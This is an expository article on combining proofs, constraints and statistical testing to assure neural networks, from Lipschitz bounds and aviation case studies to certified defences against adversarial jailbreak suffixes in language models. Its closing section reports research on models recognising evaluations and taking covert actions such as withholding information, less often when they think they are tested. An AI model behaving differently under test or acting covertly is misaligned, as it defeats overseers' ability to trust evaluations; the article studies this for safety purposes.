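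The safety specification has received less attention, although a mistake in it is just as damaging. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that when programs translate requirements from ordinary language into formal logic, the results are usually well formed but often have the wrong meaning. For example, "The aircraft must not leave the runway" could become a well-formed formula that limits the heading error θ instead of the distance p. A verifier might prove this formula for an aircraft that slowly rolls off the runway.

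## How can proof, built-in constraints and testing be combined?

A test result holds only for the input tested unless something connects that input to its neighbours. A proved limit on the network's slope does this, so a few tests can prove a claim about every input.

### From four samples to a proof

The example network s has a Lipschitz constant of 2, so its output at any point exceeds its output at a tested point by at most twice the distance between them. At (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5) the output is 1, and at (−0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5) it is 0. Every point of the square lies within √0.5, or about 0.707, of one of these four points. The output is therefore nowhere higher than

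1 + 2 × 0.707 = 2.414

This proves that s is at most 2.5. Without the constant, four passing tests at random points would show only, with 95% confidence, that the claim fails on less than 53% of the square.

Proving a tighter bound takes a finer grid. With k points along each axis, the same calculation gives an upper bound of about 2 + 0.83/k. Proving that s is at most 2.1 takes 81 points, and proving that it is at most 2.01 takes 6,889. No grid can prove the true claim that s is at most 2, because the calculated bound is always above 2.

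The Lipschitz constant needs its own proof. A tester who estimated it from slopes measured only around (−0.5, 0), where s is flat, would get zero and could then accept false robustness claims as proved.

The method also fails when there are many inputs. Two points per axis make 2^d points in d dimensions, which is about 10²³⁶ for an image of 784 pixels. Even that grid would be too coarse, because the corners of each cell would be 14 from its centre, compared with 0.707 in two dimensions, so the network would have to be about 20 times less steep to give the same bound. Requiring the network to be monotone in every input is a stronger constraint that can avoid the problem, because a single test with every input at its highest value then bounds the output everywhere, in any number of dimensions.

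### The sampling behind certified accuracy

Certificates for images need sampling for a different reason. α,β-CROWN certified 66.04% of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images for the CNN-7 network at 2/255. This percentage is an average over a sample of images, and its standard error is

√(0.66 × 0.34 / 10,000) = 0.0047

At 95% confidence, certified accuracy on new images from the same distribution is therefore at least about 65.3%. With 66 certified images out of 100, the lower bound would be only about 57%. Both bounds assume that nobody used the test images to choose the network.

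The 65.3% figure combines three kinds of evidence. The verifier proves that no permitted change alters the answer, the labels show that the answer is correct, and random sampling extends the result to new images.

If the distribution changes, the 65.3% no longer applies. A certificate computed for a photograph from a new camera is still valid, since the proof does not depend on where the photograph came from. But the verifier may certify fewer of the new photographs, or the network may mislabel more of them, and the old test set cannot show how many. *Science of Safe AI* lists this sensitivity to distribution shift among the weaknesses of probabilistic and statistical guarantees.

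### Starting from a probability that no failure is possible

A proof can reduce the amount of testing needed even if engineers don't fully trust it. Suppose the proof leads them to believe with probability 0.9 that a system can never break a certain rule, and they then run 10,000 independent tests, drawn from the operational distribution, without seeing a failure. How confident can they be that the failure rate is below one in 10,000?

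The answer depends on how the engineers spread the remaining 0.1 over possible failure rates, and they rarely have good grounds for any particular choice. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues developed in 2011, uses the least favourable choice. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) gives the general form, which finds the lowest confidence supported by any prior consistent with the engineers' stated beliefs.

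Here the least favourable choice puts the whole 0.1 just above one in 10,000. A lower rate would satisfy the claim, and a higher one would make 10,000 clean tests less likely. A system that fails once in 10,000 uses passes all the tests with probability 0.9999^10,000, or 0.368. Bayes' rule then gives

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.368) = 0.96

The engineers can be 96% confident. Without the prior belief, the zero-failure bound supports the same claim at only 63% confidence. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the 96% is a degree of belief and the 63% is how often the procedure would give a correct bound. But someone who initially treated all failure rates as equally likely would also end up 63% confident.

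The number of tests saved depends heavily on how strong the prior belief is. Reaching 95% confidence takes about 30,000 tests without a failure if there is no prior, 29,400 with a prior of 0.5, and 7,500 with a prior of 0.9. With a prior of 0.95 it takes no tests, so all the assurance comes from the prior belief.

Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, apply the same reasoning to the chance that a system will run for a given future period without failing. Suppose a safety system in a fleet of cars has a 0.5 prior probability of being free of faults and runs for a year without failing. The chance of another failure-free year is then above 80%, even in the worst case. With a prior of 0.9, it is above 95%. As the future period gets longer, the guaranteed chance falls towards the prior.

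The least favourable prior depends on the question. With a prior of 0.9 and 10,000 tests without failure, the failure rate that makes surviving another 10,000 uses least likely is about 0.7 in 10,000, which would satisfy the claim in the earlier example. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore warn against using the worst case for one claim to support another. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) solve the prediction problem for engineers who can give probabilities for several ranges of failure rates. The worst prior puts each range's probability at a single point.

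Less careful choices can be very misleading. If the engineers spread the 0.1 evenly over all failure rates from 0 to 1, their confidence after 10,000 clean tests would be 99.9996% instead of 96%. It would be so high because this seemingly pessimistic choice implies that a faulty system fails half the time on average. Almost all such systems would have failed early in testing, so a clean run seems to rule them out. Salako and Muhammad report that small departures from independence between tests can also change the results significantly.

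A single failure during testing reduces the probability that the system is free of faults from 0.9 to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as an advantage, because engineers normally withdraw a supposedly fault-free system after it fails and look for the cause.

### What could justify the 0.9?

For ordinary software, Strigini and Povyakalo suggest basing the prior on the developer's record of producing similar software without faults, or on evidence that its verification methods catch a high share of faults. They acknowledge that few organisations have such data and that nobody can be certain that past products had no faults. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) proposed experiments to test whether confidence that software is fault-free leads to sound predictions.

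For a neural network, the 0.9 makes sense only for a rule that the network could satisfy on every input. CNN-7 mislabels about 16% of unaltered test images, so the probability that it never mislabels an image is zero. But a proof that covers every valid input, or a clamp on the output, could justify a probability close to 1 for a rule such as "s is at most 2.5". Some doubt would remain because of possible bugs in the verifier, rounding in the running program and mistakes in the code that prepares the inputs. No one has the data to quantify these doubts precisely, so 0.9 would still be a judgement.

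Engineers can raise the figure by using a second verifier or a proof that a simple program can check. They can also test the verifier. Ladner and colleagues describe how ACT, one of the competing tools, compares its computed bounds with sampled runs of the network. If a faulty verifier computed a maximum of 1.9 for s, one run at (1, 0), where s = 2, would expose the error.

The 10,000 tests should run the complete system, because the proof may cover only the network. Realistic tests would probably reveal a mistake in the code that prepares the network's inputs, but not a mistake in the rule itself if the testers used the same rule to judge the results.

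The prior can allow for rare failures. If the engineers assign a probability of 0.9 to a failure rate of at most one in a million, rather than to a rate of zero, their confidence after the 10,000 tests is still 96%.

A fault-free component can also protect against an unreliable one. Strigini and Povyakalo mention work by Littlewood and Rushby on systems with two channels, either of which can keep the system safe. One channel could be a neural network and the other a simple backup, which can be small enough to verify even if the network is not. Suppose testing shows that the network fails at most once in 10,000 uses, and the backup has a 0.9 probability of being free of faults. If the network's failures are unrelated to whether the backup has a fault, both fail together at most once in 100,000 uses.

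### Counting violations

When a rule is false, one counterexample does not show how common violations are. Quantitative verification computes or bounds the share of an input region that breaks the rule. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, call this share the violation rate, and calculate it by repeatedly running an ordinary verifier:

1. Check whether any input in the region breaks the rule. If none does, the whole region is safe.
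2. Check whether any input in the region satisfies the rule. If none does, the whole region is unsafe.
3. If the region contains both kinds of input, cut it in half and repeat the process on each half.

This example applies the procedure to the false claim that s is below 1 and ignores points exactly on the cuts. The left half of the square contains no violations. The right half contains both inputs that violate the claim and inputs that satisfy it, so the procedure cuts it at x1 = 0.5. Every input to the right of this cut violates the claim, and the strip to its left is mixed. The violation rate must therefore lie between 25% and 50%. Two further rounds of cuts narrow this to between 25% and 37.5%, and the true rate is 31.25%.

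This range needs no confidence level, because it comes entirely from proofs. But it measures the share of the region's area that is unsafe, and the failure rate in use also depends on how often inputs fall in each piece. Engineers who know the operational distribution can weight each piece by its probability. They can also use the map of unsafe pieces to block the network's output there or to choose new training examples.

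The boundary of the unsafe area is partly slanted, so some pieces would still contain both safe and unsafe inputs however often the procedure cut them. Marzari and colleagues avoid this by limiting inputs to a fixed number of decimal places. In their small example, with two inputs and two decimal places, 8,951 of the 10,201 possible input pairs (87.7%) break the rule.

Exact counting is practical only for small networks. Marzari and colleagues prove that the problem is #P-complete, so it is as hard as counting the solutions of a 3-SAT puzzle. Finding a single solution is NP-complete, and researchers believe that counting them all is much harder.

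Their approximate method, CountingProVe, combines proof with random sampling. It cuts the region in two, keeps one part at random, and repeats this until the remaining piece is small enough to count its violations exactly. It then doubles the count once for every cut. This gives the right total on average, but the estimate from a single run may be far too high. The program therefore divides each run's estimate by 2^β, which limits the chance of an overestimate in that run to 2^(−β), and takes the lowest result of t runs. With β = 1 and ten runs, this limits the chance of a final overestimate to about one in 1,000. To make the runs more consistent, the program samples some violations and places each cut at their median, so that both parts contain similar numbers of violations.

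The result is a lower bound on the violation rate, whereas a safety case needs an upper bound. Applying the method to the inputs that satisfy the rule would give an upper bound, but dividing by 2^β makes that bound imprecise. Showing at 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of inputs break a rule requires a β so small that the method needs about 3,000 runs, even if every cut is perfectly balanced. Plain testing needs about 3,000 tests without a violation for the same claim, and each test runs the network only once.

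### Steering between test conditions

In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) combined driving tests with bound propagation for small networks that steer a simulated car from camera images. For each of two roads, a highway and an urban arterial, they trained one network on clear conditions only and another on clear conditions, fog, night and low sun.

At positions along each road, they rendered a clear image and a degraded one from the same camera position. They then defined every strength of the disturbance between the two as a blend:

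x(t) = (1 − t)·clear + t·degraded, with t between 0 and 1

They had first tried a physical formula for fog. Its images looked much like the simulator's, but the network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog, so they abandoned it. They also left out rain, because the simulator draws it with a random element.

The verifier computed how far the steering at any strength could differ from the same network's steering on the clear image. The researchers based the acceptable difference on the 0.67 metres of room on each side of the car in its lane. A steering error Δ that lasts T seconds at speed v moves a car with wheelbase w sideways by about v²T²Δ/(2w). At 8.9 metres per second and T = 1.85, an error of about 0.84 degrees moves the car 0.67 metres. They compared this limit with the average deviation along the whole route, because brief errors in opposite directions mostly cancel out.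 They fitted T to test drives on the highway, so the limit used in the proof depends on testing.

The table compares the laps, driven at full strength, with the verifier's results:

| Road | Training conditions | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Clear only | stayed in lane, certified | left lane, not certified | left lane, not certified |
| Highway | All four | stayed in lane, certified | stayed in lane, certified | stayed in lane, certified |
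| Arterial | Clear only | left lane, not certified | left lane, not certified | left lane, not certified |
| Arterial | All four | stayed in lane, not certified | stayed in lane, not certified | stayed in lane, certified |

The results agree in ten of the twelve cases. In the other two, the verifier also covered combinations the drives did not, in which the strength of the fog or darkness changed from one position to the next. Some of these combinations pushed the average deviation about 20% over the limit, though no single strength did.

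The average is a sum with one term for each of the arterial's 133 positions, so the worst combination of strengths can be found by finding the worst strength at each position separately. A tester could sample each of these 133 one-variable problems densely in little time, though only a bound would cover the strengths between the samples. Ghalan and colleagues therefore overstate the difficulty when they point out that ten strengths at each position would make 10¹³³ combinations, far too many to drive.

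The arterial network trained on clear images had an average deviation of 69% of the limit in full-strength fog and 37% in full-strength low sun, so a check at full strength alone would have passed it. At intermediate strengths, the deviation reached 101% and 187%. The researchers use these larger deviations to explain why the car left its lane in both conditions. But the car left its lane at full strength, where the average deviation was within the limit, so a larger deviation at another strength can't be the reason. The average deviation may not reliably predict whether the car stays in its lane. Nobody has yet run driving tests at the intermediate strengths, and Ghalan and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

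A certificate also does not show how well the network steers in clear weather. In low sun, the arterial network trained on all four conditions was certified, yet the car strayed 2.19 feet from the centre of its lane, the most allowed. It had already strayed 1.30 feet in clear conditions. Testing provided the evidence about clear-weather steering and the value of T, and proof provided the bounds between the rendered conditions. The networks had no built-in safety constraint, though the researchers kept them small to make verification practical.

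### Practice in aviation

Aviation regulators have looked at formal methods as one part of a larger body of evidence. In April 2023 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace published *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*. They concluded that formal methods can help show that a learned component is stable and robust and behaves as intended, which are among EASA's objectives for certification. They did not recommend particular tools, and said the methods needed further development to handle larger systems.

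*Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2023) describes work on a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in aircraft equipment. Ground crews use the estimate to plan maintenance, so an error is less immediately dangerous than one in a flight control system. Kirov and colleagues wanted to prove properties over all inputs, but replaced each property with a set of local ones around the points of the test dataset. They then combined abstract interpretation, which computes guaranteed ranges in the same way as bound propagation, with simulations that search for violations.

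The test data therefore determined which points the proofs covered, and the proofs supplied the evidence around each one. These local proofs add up to a global one only if the neighbourhoods cover the whole input space, as the four discs cover the square. Kirov and colleagues leave the size of the gap between local and global proof to future work. *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain* (2021) also used a verifier on two Boeing systems, to identify conditions in which they operate safely or counterexamples where they do not.

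MLEAP, an EASA project that began in 2022, drew on the report with Collins. It studied whether training data are representative, how well models generalise and how robust they are. Its test cases included speech recognition for air traffic control, collision avoidance for drones and visual inspection for maintenance. MLEAP's findings feed into EASA's rulemaking, but the industry still has no finished standard. In a 2026 conference talk, *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, Kirov described the main standard, ED-324/ARP6983, as still in development.

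A report for the US Federal Aviation Administration shows how much of a safety case lies outside the network. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) design a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown. They assign it the highest design assurance level because a failure could be catastrophic. Three cameras feed three perception units, each with a neural network and a filter that rejects unusual images. A flight management system combines their outputs.

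Other researchers had trained several versions of the network on simulated runway images. In tests, the version trained only on afternoon images had a squared error of 3.3 on other afternoon images and 68.9 on night images. Paul and colleagues chose the version trained on all four lighting conditions, which had an error of 15.7 at night, about four times its afternoon error. Having three cameras protects against one breaking, but much less against darkness, which affects all three at once. If each unit failed independently in one of every 1,000 landings, at least two would fail together in about three landings per million. Units with the same network and similar views could fail together far more often.

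The filter can't solve this by rejecting more images, because each rejection replaces a possible wrong answer with no answer, and Paul and colleagues classify both loss of steering and incorrect steering as catastrophic. A robustness proof could reduce the risk of wrong answers on slightly altered images, and tests in each lighting condition would show how often the filter leaves the aircraft without guidance.

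## How much of this reaches large language models?

The networks in aircraft take a fixed list of measurements or an image and return a few numbers, whereas a large language model takes a text and produces more text. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. A program uses these scores to pick a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

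### What changes with text

GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model must, in the worst case, try every prompt, because the model could fail on any prompt left untested. A practical verifier therefore needs a compact description of the allowed texts, such as a pattern they all match, and must use the model's internal structure.

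Small changes are also harder to define for text than for images. A language model replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers, and most verifiers consider small changes to these numbers. But two texts can have similar embeddings and opposite meanings. A global Lipschitz limit has the same problem, and ordinary attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* adds that such a limit forces attention to spread its weights fairly evenly, although many tasks need it to pick out a single token.

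A proof about a whole reply must also cover many runs of the model, since each chosen token becomes part of the next input. And nobody has a formula for "harmful" or "helpful", so even a perfect verifier would have no specification to check the model against.

### Classifiers over sentence embeddings

The safeNLP benchmark avoids most of these difficulties by verifying only a small classifier at the end of the process. A language model called Sentence-BERT first turns each sentence into a vector, and the classifier, which has only about 4,000 parameters, receives 30 numbers. One of the benchmark's two classifiers detects when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, and the other deals with medical queries to chatbots. The benchmark supplies the 1,080 sentence-classifier instances in the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues report.

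The benchmark includes variants of each sentence in the class of interest, made by changing characters, changing words or having another language model rephrase the sentence. For each sentence, the region to verify is the smallest 30-dimensional box containing the variants' embeddings. The verifier has to prove that the classifier gives every point in the box the correct label.

These instances are easy for the leading tools, but the proofs cover only what happens after Sentence-BERT has embedded the text. A new paraphrase can land outside the box, which the proof doesn't cover. The box also has 2³⁰ corners, about a billion, most of them far from any variant that the designers generated. Some points in it may correspond to no sentence, or to one with a different meaning. The designers suggest using verified classifiers as filters in front of larger systems, which is realistic for a network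 of this size, though the larger system would remain unverified.

### Edits to the text itself

A more direct specification limits the number of edits to the text. Transformers encode each word's position, so inserting one word can change the embedding of every word after it. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni explain in *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) that earlier verifiers either handled only changes that preserve length, such as word substitutions, or worked only on older recurrent networks. Their method, ARC-Tran, handles arbitrary edits to the input of decoder-only transformers, the kind used in most language models.

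Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, adapted the Lipschitz certificate instead. Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. If one edit can reduce the classifier's margin by at most 1, a margin of 2.3 guarantees the same answer after any two edits. They computed this limit for convolutional text classifiers and trained the networks to keep it low. Even on the simple task of sorting news articles into four categories, verified accuracy was only 38.8% for one edit and 13.9% for two.

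Randomly deleting tokens gives a robustness certificate for any classifier, much as adding Gaussian noise does for images. The method deletes each token with probability q, classifies the remaining text, and takes a majority vote over many random deletions. If an attacker inserts r tokens, all of them are deleted with probability q^r, and the remaining text then has the same distribution as before the attack. The winning class therefore keeps at least q^r times its original share of the vote.

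This share has to stay above one half with 20 inserted tokens, so q must be at least 0.966 even if the original vote is unanimous. On average, only three or four tokens of a 100-token prompt would then remain, too few to judge what the user is asking. The method is better suited to long inputs such as program files, which can lose more than 99% of their bytes and still have thousands left to examine. In *RS-Del*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) applied it to a malware detector and certified 91% accuracy against any 128 single-byte edits.

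### Certificates for prompt filters

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, used deletion without randomness. Their target was the adversarial suffix, a string of tokens that an attacker adds to a harmful request so that a safety filter or the model itself no longer treats it as harmful. Their procedure, erase-and-check, works as follows for suffixes of up to 20 tokens:

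1. Run the safety filter on the whole prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter again, then erase the last two, and so on up to 20.
3. Reject the prompt if the filter flags any of these 21 versions.

If the attacker added 13 tokens, the version with those 13 tokens erased is the original request. The procedure must therefore reject the attacked prompt whenever the filter classifies the original request as harmful. With Llama 2 as the filter, the certified detection rate on harmful prompts was a little over 90%.

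The guarantee covers only the harmful requests that the filter recognises, so if it recognises 92 of 100, the other eight have no guarantee. It also does not cover attackers who rephrase a request instead of adding to it. More checks give the filter more chances to reject harmless prompts by mistake. If it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts and its errors were independent, 21 checks would reject 19% of harmless prompts. In practice, the versions of a prompt being checked resemble one another, so the rate should be lower.

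The procedure is much slower if the attacker can insert tokens anywhere. For a 100-token prompt in which up to three of the tokens may have been inserted, the filter has to check 166,751 versions.

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) proposed a faster alternative that randomly changes some of the characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote over the model's replies. Its guarantee, unlike that of erase-and-check, assumes that an adversarial suffix stops working once at least k of its characters change. If k is 5 and SmoothLLM changes each of a suffix's 100 characters with probability 0.1, the attack fails in about 98% of copies. But k depends on the attack, and an attacker can look for a suffix that survives more changes.

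### Inside a pretrained transformer

Proofs about the language model itself have to deal with attention, where each score between two tokens is a sum of products whose factors both depend on the input. If two numbers q and k each lie between −1 and 1, the tightest flat bounds on their product still allow any value from −1 to 1 at q = k = 0, where the true product is zero. Huang, Wei and colleagues address this looseness in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* with adjustable linear bounds for the products.

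In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead keep the products as quadratic expressions and use the fact that the attention weights on all tokens add up to 1. Suppose there are three tokens, with weights in the ranges 0.45–0.7, 0.2–0.5 and 0.15–0.4. Based on the ranges alone, the second weight could be 0.5 while the first is 0.45. But since the weights add up to 1 and the first and third are at least 0.45 and 0.15, the second is at most 0.4, so the first token always gets the most attention.

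The researchers used this method to check whether changing each number in the embeddings by up to 0.002 could alter the next token that GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, ranks highest. They certified 45 of 50 inputs when they compared the top-ranked token only with the next 19, and 20 of 50 when they compared it with the whole vocabulary. They know of no earlier result of this kind for a model of that size.

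These certificates are weaker than they seem. Zhang, Huang and colleagues approximate the stack of layers by its slopes at the original input and add an allowance for the error. A proven allowance exists, but on a small test transformer it was at least 75 times as large as an estimate from samples, so for GPT-2 they used double the sampled estimate. They describe their results as sound, but a doubled estimate is not a proven bound. It is reassuring, though, that attacks found no counterexample in 450 trials across two models.

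The perturbations are also very small. A change of 0.002 is at most about 7% of the distance to the nearest embedding of a different token, so the set contains only one actual prompt, and no certificate covers even one changed word. Each certificate also applies to only one next token. If 90% of tokens had certificates, independently of one another, only about 35% of ten-token replies would have one at every step.

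The method is slower and less precise on larger models. For GPT-2 medium, with 355 million parameters, certifying which token gets the most attention in the second layer took about 45 minutes per input and succeeded 41% of the time. Based on attacks, up to 91% of these cases might be robust.

Changing a real word is much more likely to change the model's prediction. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) replaced a single word with a synonym from a standard dictionary, and GPT-2's predicted next token changed 21% of the time. Some of these changes may be harmless, since a sentence can continue in several reasonable ways. But it would often be impossible to certify that the next token stays the same after any such substitution, because that claim would be false.

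### Checking explanations of a model

Ladner and Althoff were mainly interested in networks that researchers use to interpret language models. Such a network imitates part of the language model, but it activates only a few of its own units at a time. Each unit has a label describing the inputs that activate it. In one example, a request about cultivating a pathogen activated units related to pathogens. After a slight rewording, the most active units related to workplace culture, so a safety auditor who relied on the labels would have let the request through.

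A verifier can bound the difference between the imitation and the original over a set of inputs. For GPT-2, both the proven bounds and the differences that attacks found generally grew in later layers, so loose bounds alone do not explain the growth. Retraining one imitation network to reduce the proven bound cut it by about 90%, but even then only two or three of the network's 20 most active units provably stayed in the top 20 after a change of wording.

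These proofs cover one layer at a time. Existing verifiers cannot carry a set of altered sentences through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff ran some altered sentences through it, recorded the values that reached each layer, and verified the region between those values. An altered sentence they did not run could produce values outside that region.

A different kind of explanation identifies a circuit, a small part of a network that supposedly accounts for some behaviour. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use a verifier to check that a circuit agrees with the full network over a continuous region. They run both on the same input and bound the difference between their outputs.

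The example network s shows why the region matters. At (0.2, 0.6) the second unit is inactive, so a circuit containing only the first unit reproduces s exactly. It does the same for every input within 0.1 of that point in each coordinate, because x1 − x2 never rises above −0.2 there. But if each coordinate can change by 0.3, x1 − x2 can reach 0.2, and the circuit can be wrong by that amount, which a test at the original point would not reveal.

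To find a small circuit, the program removes parts one at a time and keeps each removal only if the verifier still proves agreement. This can leave unnecessary parts. Suppose two units have large outputs that always cancel. Removing either one would change the result greatly, so the program would keep both, even though removing them together would change nothing. Hadad and colleagues define stronger kinds of minimality to address such cases, but these take more computation to establish. Their experiments use vision networks, where the circuits found by sampling failed under even tiny changes to the input.

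*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) applies formal verification to transformer circuits by limiting the claim to a finite set of task inputs and a few candidate answers. A solver can then check that a circuit gives the same answers as the model on that task. The restriction makes proof feasible, but the result does not extend to prompts outside the task.

### Compact proofs

An explanation can also shorten a proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied small transformers trained to return the largest number in a list. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 16.8 million possible lists, so a computer can prove the exact accuracy by trying them all. With ten numbers, there are about 10¹⁸ lists, which is too many to try.

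These transformers give most of their attention to the largest number and copy it to the output. A proof can use this by grouping lists that have, for example, the same largest number, second-largest number and last number. For each group, it calculates the most attention that the smaller numbers could draw away from the largest. If the transformer would still output the largest number in that worst case, it is right on every list in the group. This gives a lower bound on accuracy over all lists, with no sampling error.

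A shorter proof usually gives a weaker bound because it treats more lists as the worst in their group. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on 151 trained transformers and found that shorter proofs required more understanding of how the network works, and that for a given length, a more accurate understanding gave a tighter bound. The monotonicity argument that bounds s with a single calculation is a compact proof of the same kind.

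The main obstacle is the part of each weight matrix that the explanation leaves out. This remainder often looks like random noise whose effects mostly cancel in practice. A short proof can bound the size of the noise but can't show that it cancels, so it has to assume that all the errors push in the harmful direction. These worst-case errors add up within a layer and compound across layers. A large language model has many layers and no complete explanation of what they do, so the method is a long way from proving anything useful about one.

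### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

Without a proof, a developer might still want to know how often a model produces a dangerous output. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied this problem on transformers with one, two and four layers. They drew inputs from simple random distributions and estimated how likely the model was to rank a particular token highest. The true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They could check their estimates because these models are small enough to run four billion times.

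Each method could use about as much computation as 65,536 runs. If the true probability is one in ten million, that many random samples have only a 0.7% chance of containing a single case. Wu and Hilton compared two alternatives:

- Importance sampling uses a search to find inputs that make the token likelier.
- Activation extrapolation runs ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to the values inside the model, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the token.

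Importance sampling did best, followed by extrapolation and then plain sampling. Extrapolation does not need to find a failing input, but like RoMA, it depends on an assumption about the shape of the distribution.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, worked with full-size models. They assigned each query an elicitation probability p, the chance that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. A developer can estimate p by sampling repeated replies or, if the behaviour is producing a specific text, calculate it from the model's token probabilities. Most queries have a tiny p, and the researchers forecast the highest p among all the queries that users will send.

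Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the highest value of −log(−log p) should rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. Suppose the worst of 1,000 test queries has a p of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 10,000 has a p of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk to two-thirds of its size, and the linear trend means that each further tenfold increase in queries multiplies it by two-thirds again. The forecast for the worst of a million queries is then about 10⁻¹·⁸, or 1.7%.

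The researchers found that such forecasts could predict unwanted behaviour at up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. This is useful for a developer who can test thousands of queries before release but expects millions afterwards. However, the forecasts are extrapolations, which assume that the straight line continues and that test queries come from the same distribution as real ones. Users who discover a new attack would break the second assumption.

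### When a model can recognise a test

Every sampling argument also assumes that the system behaves in use as it did under test. An image classifier can distinguish testing from use only through differences in the images, but a language model may detect a test from an artificial scenario or an unusually convenient opportunity to misbehave, and respond differently.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge whether a transcript came from a test or from real use. Each model's score was the probability that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a group of people scored 0.92. Newer models may well do better.

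Recognising a test matters for safety only if it changes what the model does. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, September 2025) provides evidence that it does. The paper, published by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, measured covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information the user would want. Training reduced the rate of these actions from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 model and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

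But the models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. When the researchers edited this reasoning to say that the situation was a test, the models took covert actions less often, and when they edited it to say that it was not, the models took them more often. The researchers therefore could not rule out that part of the improvement came from models recognising the tests. The written reasoning may also understate the problem, since a model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them.

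A model's ability to recognise tests weakens the statistical bound on its failure rate. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and otherwise behaves as it would in use. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the usual bound on the failure rate is 0.03%. If the model recognised 90% of the tests, only about 1,000 were informative, and the bound rises to 0.3%. If it recognised all of them, they provide no bound. The tester usually doesn't know how many tests the model recognised, and can't find out by running more tests of the same kind.

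Developers can make tests harder for a model to recognise by replaying records of real conversations. This works best for common requests, because the records contain few of the rare, high-stakes situations in which a failure would do the most damage. Testers have to invent most of those situations, and a model is more likely to recognise an invented situation as a test.
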